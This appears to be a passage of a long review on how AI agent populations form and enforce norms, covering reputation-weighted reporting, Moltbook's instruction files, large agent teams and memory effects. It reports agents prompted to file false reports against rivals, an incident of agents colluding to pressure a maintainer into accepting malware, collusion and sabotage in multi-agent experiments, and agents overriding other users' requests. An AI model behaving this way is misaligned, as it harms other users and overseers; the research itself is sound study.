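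**EscRepVote** makes laundering harder. A false report lowers an agent's reputation by more than a valid one raises it, and the penalty grows with each false report.

### The reputation formulas

Under RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has the reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

The 2 and the 3 have the same effect as starting each agent with three earlier reports, two of them valid. This reduces the effect of early mistakes, so a new agent whose first report is false drops from 0.67 to 2/4, or 0.5, and can recover.

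EscRepVote replaces f with a larger penalty. If every false report simply counted three times, the penalty would be 3f. With escalation, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which adds up to 3f(f + 1)/2. For an agent with two valid and two false reports, the three versions give:

- RepVote: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or 0.57
- Threefold penalty: (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 6) = 4/11, or 0.36
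- Threefold penalty with escalation (EscRepVote): (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 9) = 4/14, or 0.29

Two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.57 or 0.36 are enough to trigger a check, but it takes three from agents with 0.29. The difference grows if half of an agent's reports continue to be false:

| Valid and false reports | RepVote | Threefold penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
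| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Under RepVote, the reputation levels off at 0.5, or at 0.25 with a threefold penalty. Under EscRepVote, it falls toward zero because the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while credit grows only linearly with the number of valid ones.

The same formulas give the number of valid reports an agent needs to launder its false ones. With v valid reports and a total penalty of F, an agent's reputation is at least 2/3 when 3(2 + v) ≥ 2(3 + v + F), which simplifies to v ≥ 2F. An agent can therefore file ten false reports and still trigger a check alone if it has 20 valid reports under RepVote, 60 with a threefold penalty, or 330 under EscRepVote.

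Escalation eventually penalizes honest agents too. If 5% of an honest agent's reports are mistaken, its reputation under EscRepVote falls to 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but on a platform that runs for months, the operator would have to let old mistakes expire, which would also make laundering somewhat easier again for patient agents.

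### How well the mechanisms worked

A good mechanism removes violators quickly and leaves the other agents alone. After each round, Ye and Steinhardt recorded the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that the platform had removed so far. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, which would be a diagonal if agents were removed at random. Their measure, normalized AUC, is the area under the curve divided by the area under the diagonal over the same range. For example, a straight line that ends with 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents removed scores 3. A score of 1 is no better than random removal, and a score below 1 is worse.

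The table gives the average scores over eight runs, with the best in each row in bold.

| Environment | How the bad agents were made | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
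| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
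| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Given a hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism is best in every setting. EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and trails RepVote by 0.01 in the other. Naive does worse than chance in five settings.

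Backfire performs best in five of the six settings in which the prompt mentions abusing reports. Frequent false reports expose the agents that file them, and Backfire is the only one of the five mechanisms that removes agents for false reporting. But with fine-tuned chatbot agents it scores 0.72, the lowest figure in the table, because it also removes agents after good agents' mistakes and the verifier's errors. An operator who knows that agents are widely abusing reports might therefore choose Backfire, but EscRepVote is safer when the kind of bad actor is unknown.

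Small differences in the table mean little, because repeating the same setting could change a score by more than half a point. Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again, with four runs per setting, to test other penalty factors. With the same threefold factor as before, the score for fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76, and for chatbot agents told to win it was 3.13 instead of 3.93. A factor of 3 did best in six of the nine settings, and a factor of 5 or 7 did best in the other three, with no clear pattern.

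EscRepVote also used less computation for verification than Checked in eight of the 12 settings. Across the settings, it used between 0.63 and 1.71 times as much as Checked.

Much of the benefit of reputation probably comes from the weakness of the verifier. Under Checked, RepVote and EscRepVote, the platform removes an agent only if Qwen3-0.6B upholds a report against it. With a perfect verifier, the platform would therefore never remove a compliant agent, however many false reports came in. Reputation reduces how often the verifier can make a mistake. Operators could also put the savings toward a stronger verifier, though it isn't clear how the mechanisms would then rank.

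### What the simulations leave out

The simulated agents were either good or bad throughout, and half were bad. Most agents on a real platform would presumably break a rule now and then, and some might behave well until they had enough reputation for a false report against one important rival to be believed. The formulas don't cover that second kind of agent, because they assume that an agent's share of false reports stays constant.

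The population was also fixed. On an open platform, someone whose agent has lost its reputation could register a new agent and start again at 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. Lowering the starting reputation would prevent this, but honest newcomers would then need others to back their reports.

Removal was the only penalty, so every wrongful decision did as much harm as possible. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility as alternatives, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the deterrent.

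Language models judged the agents both during and after the runs, and the experiments didn't include attacks on the judges. The verifier's prompt contains the reporter's explanation, so an attacker could write one designed to mislead the verifier. The scores also depend on GPT-5-mini, which counted an agent as a violator if it flagged the agent at any point in the run. An agent that the platform removed before its first violation therefore counted as compliant.

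Finally, a violation that nobody reports goes unpunished. Ye and Steinhardt propose requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds, or paying a small reward for reports that pass verification. Either would address Axelrod's problem more directly than a metanorm does, because the platform, rather than other agents, would make enforcement worth the effort. Each would probably create new ways to cheat, such as two agents staging violations for each other to report.

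### Learning from sanctions

Moderation can also teach agents what the rules are. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (*PNAS*, January 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a population learns to enforce and obey rules from scratch. They trained small neural networks by trial and error to collect berries in a simple two-dimensional world. A berry was normally worth 4 points, but starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous one, each berry it ate was worth only 1. The delay hid the cause, and populations without rules never learned to avoid the poison.

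In other populations, eating a poisonous berry made an agent appear a different color to the others. A punisher gained 15 points for punishing an agent marked in this way, and the target lost 35, but a punisher lost 20 points for punishing an unmarked agent. These agents did learn to avoid the poison, because the penalty came much sooner than the illness.

A third set of populations had the useful rule and an arbitrary one against eating a harmless berry. In the middle of training, they earned more than populations with only the useful rule. The extra rule led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Punishing works the same way for every rule, and once agents were good at it, others learned to comply faster. The benefit was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and found a significant difference in three, or two after correcting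 for multiple comparisons.

This result is not a good reason to give language-model agents pointless rules. Language models can already file reports, and false accusations were not a problem in the berry world because the program marked violators without error and rewarded agents only for punishing marked violators. But in both this study and Axelrod's simulation, enforcement depended on a steady supply of violations. An operator could perhaps maintain that supply safely by occasionally staging a harmless violation, which would also show whether agents still report what they see.

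In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred a community's rules by watching experienced members, and the rules survived as the membership changed. The agents faced no sanctions, so the study does not show why a self-interested agent would obey.

Language models seem to be bad at this kind of learning. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested them on 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer running on Gemma-3 4B joined two GPT-5-nano agents to discuss difficult exam questions. If its message broke the rule, the others answered only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer largely failed to learn the rules from a record of its last ten discussions, and replacing Gemma with a Claude Sonnet model didn't solve the problem.

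Results improved when the experimenters added a separate component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community's rules, though success varied with the rule and the model. The newcomer also copied personal habits of the other agents that nobody enforced. Wynn and colleagues then made these habits burdensome, for example by having an agent write a sonnet before each answer, and limited the newcomer's responses to 200 words. The newcomer didn't manage to drop the useless habits and still follow the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the editing component, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

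Unexplained sanctions are therefore a poor way to teach language models a rule. In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, agents saw which agents the platform had removed, but not why. An operator could publish the rule and the offending act with each removal. Wynn and colleagues left out such explanations because they would have reduced the test to following instructions, but an operator benefits if agents can simply follow instructions.

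## Rules and advice on live networks of agents

An operator can build a rule into the platform's software or write it into the text that agents read. A rule in the software is a hard constraint, which applies whatever the agent decides. For example, a server can reject an agent's comments after the first 100 each day. A rule in the text is soft guidance, which the agent may ignore. Outside simulations, researchers have mostly compared the two on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

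### How Moltbook instructs its agents

On Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, agents post in topical communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Each agent has a karma score that is supposed to reflect the approval it has earned. Officially, people can only watch.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments by about 120,000 agents between January 27 and March 9, 2026. The typical agent in their account runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and carries out a list of recurring tasks. Moltbook reaches the agent through text files:

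1. The owner installs skill.md, which describes what an agent can do on the platform and has the agent add Moltbook to its recurring tasks.
2. At each check-in, the agent downloads heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server. Check-ins came every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from February 5.
3. The agent works through heartbeat.md step by step. It reads the feed, perhaps comments on a post, perhaps writes one of its own, and then stops until the next check-in.

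A third file, rules.md, lists limits such as how much a new agent may post.

Moltbook can change the behavior of tens of thousands of agents within about half an hour by editing one file, without asking the agents' owners. It has few other ways to influence them. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents keep no memory between sessions and gain nothing by taking part.

The votes carried little information. Almost all comments (97.3%) never got an upvote, and posts got 163 upvotes for every downvote. Long posts did hardly better than short ones. Karma had almost no relation to participation. The agent with the highest karma, 235,000, had written only four posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such scores did not come from activity on the platform.

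Few agents stayed long. Of the 53,809 that posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped doing either more than two days before the study ended. Moltbook drew interest from investors, including Meta, and kept rewriting its instructions, but by early March its past posts made it look much busier than it was. The turnover matters for norms because agents that leave within weeks and remember nothing between sessions have little chance to learn what the others expect of them.

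### Six changes in five weeks

The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had saved 41 copies of the three files. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the copies, found six changes, and measured what happened on the platform in the seven days before and after each change (four days after the last).

| Date | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
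| February 5 | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that got a comment fell from 90% to 32%. The median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. |
| February 8 | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, m/general | Crypto posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Their share fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. |
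| February 25 | A math puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser advice on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam share from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About March 1 | A new checklist, with steps for replying and upvoting and a line against routine posting | Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behavior at once and that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. The claim about soft guidance is plausible, but the claim about hard constraints rests mainly on the new-agent limits and the crypto rule, and neither result holds up well.

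If actions are posts plus comments, as elsewhere in the study, the average new agent wrote 3.8 posts and 29.1 comments on its first day before the limits were introduced, and 3.6 posts and 0.4 comments afterwards. A limit of 20 comments can't explain a fall to 0.4. The average of 3.6 posts is also above the limit of three, so either the server did not enforce the limit strictly or the study's "first day" differs from an agent's first 24 hours.

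The newcomers had probably changed. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that on February 9, the day after the limits came in, agents published 356,389 posts in a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, 96% of that day's total. Each was a short line of code that claimed some tokens. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the peak came two or three days later and was lower, at 148,897 posts a day, and comments dropped below 10,000. In both datasets, the surge falls in the week after the limits. The number of new agents also nearly tripled, from 24,478 to 68,629. Somebody who sets up an account to claim tokens has no reason to make it comment, with or without a limit.

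The crypto figures can be checked more directly, because the study gives both the number of posts and their share of the total. Before the rule, the 24,055 crypto posts a day were 40.5% of the total, so m/general had about 59,400 posts a day. The same calculation gives about 11,700 afterwards. Posts on other subjects therefore fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, although no rule forbade them. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, about 5,100 a day would have remained. The actual number was 18% lower, which is a better estimate of the rule's effect than the overall 83% fall in crypto posts.

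Later changes in crypto's share of posts also suggest that the rule was weak. Crypto made up 15.1% of posts in m/general in the week before February 25 and 53.1% in the week after, though the rule was presumably still in the file. The token traders' activity seems to have affected the share more than the rule did.

The puzzle may have worked better than the table suggests. Posts stay out of public view until they pass it, and the share of posts waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. Multiplying the daily totals by the share of verified posts gives about 7,300 visible posts a day before the change and 8,700 after, an increase of 19%, while submissions rose 160%. But posts already carried verification labels before February 25, so the two periods may not be fully comparable.

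### Which of the rules were hard

The crypto "filter" that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe was a sentence added to skill.md: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." The halving of posts in March, which they also attribute to a structural constraint, followed another instruction to agents, not to post "just because it's been a while". Both instructions are soft guidance if a constraint counts as structural only when software enforces it.

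The comment limit of January 31 looks much more like a hard constraint, but it's the only change with no visible effect. It may never have been enforced. On the busiest day in early February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments, which would have taken 22,000 agents all commenting up to the limit. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the number of active agents at over 15,000 a day during that period.

The study comes closer to comparing specific instructions ("do not post X here") with general encouragement ("upvote good posts") than to comparing enforced limits with advice. The specific instructions seem to work better, but an operator who reads that "hard constraints work" and adds a firm sentence to a prompt has not added a hard constraint. If a limit has to hold, the server needs to enforce it.

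### Why advice did little outside the checklist

The contrast between commenting and voting is the clearest evidence that the checklist influenced what agents did. Commenting was on the checklist in heartbeat.md from the start. Upvoting appeared only in skill.md, along with advice to correct wrong posts and welcome newcomers. Agents commented in enormous numbers but hardly voted. One post had more than 25,000 comments and two upvotes. Replying to comments on one's own posts wasn't on the checklist either, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads.

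A language model acts on the text in its context. At a check-in, that text is heartbeat.md, and an agent without memory may not have read skill.md since installation. Even if both files are in its context, a numbered step specifies when to act, unlike advice such as "upvote good posts". Once the agent has finished every step, nothing prompts it to do more.

Agents also treat examples as instructions. Every code example in the 41 archived files posts to m/general, which ended up with 63.4% of all posts. Token claims made up 64.1% of the posts in m/general. Excluding all token claims, m/general still has 38% of the remaining posts, while the median community has two posts in total. Nobody advised agents to use m/general. They copied the one worked example they had, so designers should choose the defaults in examples as carefully as the rules.

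The new checklist of March was a chance to test the explanation, because it turned both missing behaviors into steps. The results are thin:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that received an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Posts that received an upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Threads in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasize a 10.7% rise in comment upvotes, but this is an increase of less than half a percentage point, and upvoting of posts fell. Giving top priority to replying to activity on one's own posts made no difference. The researchers suggest that the effect needs more than four days to appear. It isn't clear why it would, since an agent that follows the file has the new version within half an hour.

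Many of the busiest accounts may not follow the file. Among the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end, more than a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. The most active account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a language model to read a post and write an answer. These accounts look like ordinary scripts, which a rewritten prompt would not affect, so any measurement of what the new steps did would have to exclude them.

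The wording may matter too. "Upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy" names a specific action, but it leaves the agent to decide whether it enjoyed anything. An instruction to vote up or down on each of the first five posts it reads would leave less to the agent's discretion, although the votes would be only as reliable as the model's judgment of the posts.

Some patterns didn't change after any of the six edits. 62% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology in their profiles, and agents' tone stays agreeable everywhere. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these patterns to the underlying models and doubt that new instructions could fix them. But none of the six edits dealt with tone or profiles, so the data don't show whether an instruction about either would have helped.

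### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a change from the effects of everything else that happened at the same time. Moltbook's six changes came within about 30 days, and each comparison covers a week before and a week after, so every comparison includes another change. The week after February 5, for example, includes both the limits on new agents and the token flood of February 9. A flood of machine-written posts that nobody answers is enough to explain why the share of posts with comments collapsed, regardless of the check-in interval.

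The dates are also uncertain, because an archived copy shows only that a file had changed by the day it was archived. There are only 12 copies of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md for the whole period. The new checklist appears in a copy from March 5, and Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that it went live around March 1.

Without a control group, we also can't know what the same agents would have done under the old file. Moltbook could easily have created one, because every agent downloads its instructions from one server. The server could give a random half of the agents the new version and the rest the old version for a week. The halves would still influence each other through the shared feed, so for a change meant to affect the whole conversation, assigning entire communities to one version or the other would be better. This is feasible because 85.6% of agents take part in only one community,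 according to Feng and colleagues. Any operator who distributes instructions centrally can do the same.

### Whether the agents police one another

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents enforce norms. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found signs of this in a study of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They flagged a post as an instruction if it contained any of a list of cue words, such as "run", "execute", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of the posts did. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a phrase like "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules", and as endorsement if it contained one like "good idea".

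Most comments were neither endorsement nor enforcement, and endorsement was more common than enforcement. But enforcement made up a larger share of comments on posts that gave instructions than on other posts. Manik and Wang take this as evidence that agents selectively challenge risky advice without any human oversight.

Keywords are a weak basis for that conclusion. A post that explains how to run a program will attract comments about software, which often contain the word "unsafe" even when they say the program is safe. The score also measures whether a post gives instructions, not whether the instructions are dangerous, so a recipe would count. Manik and Wang show the difference in a chart without stating its size, and they couldn't tell whether any agent acted on a post or held back because of a warning.

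Feng and colleagues have a better test, because the token posts are easy to recognize and were plainly off topic in most places. They looked at 160 communities unrelated to crypto and found token posts in 47. They then found 886 posts in ordinary language that discussed the scheme. A language model classified 305 of these as complaints, including 217 strong ones such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Of the 30 affected communities that discussed the scheme, 21 had at least one complaint, as did 30 of the 60 communities that discussed it without receiving any token posts.

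These complaints object to an actual breach, and they suggest that at least some agents treat staying on topic as a standard that others should meet. But the dataset contains almost 600,000 token posts, nearly 2,000 for every complaint, and in 17 of the affected communities nobody discussed the scheme. A complaint also has no consequences for the offender, especially if the offender is a script that never reads replies.

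Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for something closer to a sanction and found almost nothing. They counted 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments, and a classifier trained on human debates labeled only 0.01% of replies as disagreement. They also used a human-labeled sample to sort about 2.5 million posts and comments by harmfulness, and classed 27.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts that published the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. They conclude that there is no evidence that agents enforce community norms.

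Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as enforcement:

| Study | What counts as enforcement | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | A comment with a warning phrase | More common under posts that give instructions |
| Feng and colleagues | A post that objects to off-topic token posts | 305 complaints |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Downvotes, disagreement in replies | Almost none |

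The three findings are compatible, because agents may sometimes voice a norm but almost never penalize those who break it. The complaints are some evidence that norms exist, in the sense of standards that agents expect of one another. But they don't show that these norms affect behavior, because nobody has shown that an agent changed what it did after a warning or a complaint.

Each measure is incomplete. Zerhoudi and colleagues didn't search for warnings, and their classifier may have missed them, since "don't run this, it will leak your keys" doesn't read much like part of a debate. Downvotes are a poor guide to what agents would be willing to do, because the checklist never included casting them. In the simulated marketing network described earlier, agents did report one another, but their prompts mentioned reports. A system that weights reports by the reporter's reputation would have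 had almost no data to use on Moltbook.

The dates may also matter. Manik and Wang's dataset is so small that it probably covers only the platform's first days. It contains about one comment for every seven posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 90% of posts in the week before February 5 received at least one comment. If Manik and Wang's dataset covers the same days, it must have missed most comments, and those it includes may not be typical. Feng and colleagues' data stop at the end of February and are dominated by a single flood, an unusually blatant breach of the kind most likely to provoke complaints.

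Nobody can say how many of the objections came from agents acting on their own. Manik and Wang's dataset is supposed to contain no human writing, but owners write their agents' prompts and can tell them what to post. An irritated owner could easily have produced some of the complaints about spam. Registering an agent takes one request to the server, then an email and a post on X to link the agent to a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a security report by Gal Nagli that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

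The same uncertainty applies to the harmful posts. Almost every X account in the data is linked to exactly one agent, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take to mean that nobody ran large groups of agents. But 98.8% of those accounts use the default picture, and the median account has no followers. One would expect accounts like these if some people had created many of them to run groups of agents, and an earlier study that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite found coordinated networks of bots.

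The most useful finding for an operator may be that ten accounts out of 30,528 produced 20.5% of the harmful items. An enforced limit on how much any one account can publish would have prevented many of these items without requiring agents to police anyone.

### Whether votes influence agents

Votes could steer agents even if they are a poor measure of quality. Feng and colleagues compared the activity of about 45,000 agents with positive karma before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Popular agents published most of their posts afterwards, and these later posts were less similar to the interests in their profiles. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a response to reward.

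A simpler possibility is that posts got the most votes soon after the agents joined, when the feed was less crowded. Most of an agent's posts would then come after its most successful one, even if it never looked at a vote. Agents also drift away from their profiles in general. Among those active for at least a week, the average similarity between profile and content fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions can respond to a vote only if something shows it the vote, and the checklist didn't direct agents to activity on their own posts until March, after Feng and colleagues' data end.

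### Teams that work for one owner

Moltbook's agents have no common task and nobody in charge. The division between rules and advice looks different in the large teams of agents that companies run with a common task and someone in charge. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents running an early version of that model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

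The safety rules were hard constraints. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a virtual machine that had no internet access and could reach only a gateway to the model, the shared files and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. A grader checked every submitted proof, so a wrong proof could not count as progress.

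Soft guidance was almost the only control on how the agents organized themselves. The prompt made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It told the lead to split up the work and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The lead also received nineteen automatic reminders of how much time was left. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Claiming tasks works much like a convention, because a claim is useful only if other agents look for it and leave the task alone.

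The team had a head start that included 47 lemmas proved in an earlier 11-day Anthropic project. Early attempts in that project failed because the agents lost track of what had been done and stopped collaborating. A platform solved this by recording how each statement depended on smaller ones and showing which were ready to work on. According to Anthropic's account of the project, the agents also checked one another's statements before proving them. This form of peer enforcement, which Moltbook never had, had an obvious benefit for everyone, since proving a wrongly worded statement is wasted work.

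Light guidance was probably enough for the 1,000 agents because they shared a goal, had one owner and could rely on an automatic check of the results. There was no comparison team without a lead, so the hierarchy's contribution is unknown. Their success also doesn't show that such teams behave well without the sandbox and the monitors. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a recent incident in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware.

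Agents have more trouble when nobody is clearly in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. The agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a defined request and a defined answer, but do worse when they must deal with each other as lasting peers with different goals.

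*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four everyday settings where several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and setting, teams stalled as they grew, agents overrode other users' requests, or agents made unsupported claims about other people.

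Paliskara and colleagues also tried to fix these problems, and each kind of rule helped in at least one case. When agents shared a budget, naming a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. For the food orders, the researchers used a hard constraint that blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than simply running them again, which sometimes works by luck. The agents were still free to decide what to order once they had seen what the others wanted.

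## Memory: individual histories and shared records

An agent that answers a complaint may act on its own record of earlier complaints, or on a note that another agent left in a shared file. It may also copy the agents around it, whose behavior may result from events that none of them has a record of. A designer has to distinguish these three influences, because clearing an agent's memory window (the past interactions it can consult) doesn't delete the shared file, and deleting the file as well doesn't necessarily change what the group does.

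### How much an agent should remember

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game on a fixed network in which each agent had three neighbors. In each round, a program picked two linked agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 otherwise. Depending on the run, agents could see their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. The study ran each combination of eight networks and three memory lengths 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

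In the four networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralized, few of an agent's neighbors are linked to each other, and short chains of links connect all the agents. The four centralized networks have tighter clusters or longer chains, and some agents act as bridges between different parts of the network. No agent is a hub, because each has three links. A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use fell to about its final level and stayed there, whatever that level was.

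| Network | Meetings remembered | Rounds until the group settled | Meetings that matched at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralized | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralized | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralized | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in the decentralized networks but made it almost five times faster in the centralized ones. However, the fast groups settled with different clusters using different letters. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use. Part of the gain in speed may come from how the study defines settling, because a group that stops at three letters needs less agreement than one that continues to a single letter.

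Match rates stay high despite the split. A network of this size has 24 links, so if only two of them connect agents that use different letters, about 92% of meetings still match. An operator who checks only whether pairs of agents work well together could easily miss the two incompatible conventions. The split would show first in the agents on the bridges, which matched less often than their neighbors in all eight networks.

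### Fictitious play

The agents' choices fit a simple rule that game theorists call fictitious play. An agent that follows it assumes that its next partner will act as its recent partners did, and gives the best reply to that. If b is the share of remembered partners that chose a given letter, the agent expects choosing that letter to earn

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50.

This rises with b, so the agent answers with its partners' most frequent recent choice.

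Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared fictitious play with reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats whatever has earned it the most reward. Suppose an agent remembers two meetings in which it said M and its partner said Q. Under fictitious play it would now say Q, but under reinforcement learning it would only avoid M, because it has no experience with the other nine letters. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory window length, and its advantage was largest when they remembered two meetings.

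Under this rule, a long memory slows change. Suppose an agent remembers ten partners, all of which chose A, and everyone it meets from now on chooses B. Each meeting adds a B to its record and pushes out an A. After five meetings the record is tied, and after the sixth, B leads by six to four, so the agent switches. An agent that remembers only its last two partners would switch after two meetings.

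Few agents meet only B, though. An agent at the edge of a cluster might have two neighbors that use A and one that uses B, so a third of its meetings are with B. If its record starts full of A and a tie doesn't make it switch, it has a 58% chance of switching at least once in the next ten meetings with a window of two, and an 8% chance with a window of ten. Agents with short memories therefore keep switching letters at the edges of clusters, and one letter can gradually take over. With long memories the edges soon stop moving, which is probably why the centralized groups settled so fast and stayed divided. A decentralized network has fewer sheltered clusters, so a long memory mostly delays the spread of the winning letter.

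Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that shaping what agents know about each other matters more than shaping their rewards. Their experiment can't show this, because the reward was the same for every letter. Under fictitious play, an agent's choices also depend on rewards. In the handover game described earlier, the reward for matching is 2 under the safe convention A and 3 under the unsafe convention B. With a window of ten, an agent would leave A after five encounters with B, but would leave B only after seven encounters with A.

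The results come from one model and small networks. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95% of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 94% of the time. This suggests that the rule applies to other models, but the outcomes may still differ because small differences between models can compound when agents interact.

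Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recommend short memories and decentralized networks when the goal is shared standards. But a committed minority can more easily convert agents with short memories. An operator could perhaps start with a short memory window and lengthen it once the agents agree, though the experiment kept the window fixed throughout each run.

### Memory in a social dilemma

Longer memory can also destroy cooperation. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents moved around a square surface and played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors lost 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 2. These payoffs shrank with distance. Every agent could see what its neighbors were currently doing, and its prompt also listed its most recent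 meetings with each of them, up to a limit that ranged from zero to three. In one version, the prompt gave each agent random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

| Meetings remembered with each neighbor | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Agents with personality scores and no memory gathered in large cooperative clusters. When they remembered one meeting, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and when they remembered three, the agents scattered and defected. Hishiki and colleagues used a small language model to rate the tone of the agents' explanations from −1 to 1. Sentences that referred to the past averaged +0.60 without memory and −0.24 when agents remembered three meetings. Agents with longer memories also had lower tone scores in the first 30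 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level, so the collapse of cooperation alone doesn't explain the difference in tone.

The design produced many defections for agents to remember. Half the agents started as defectors, and the program later reversed 3% of all choices at random, without marking the reversals in the agents' records. Even if every agent meant to cooperate, one with 15 neighbors would find at least one accidental defection in its records 37% of the time if it remembered one meeting with each neighbor, and 75% of the time if it remembered three.

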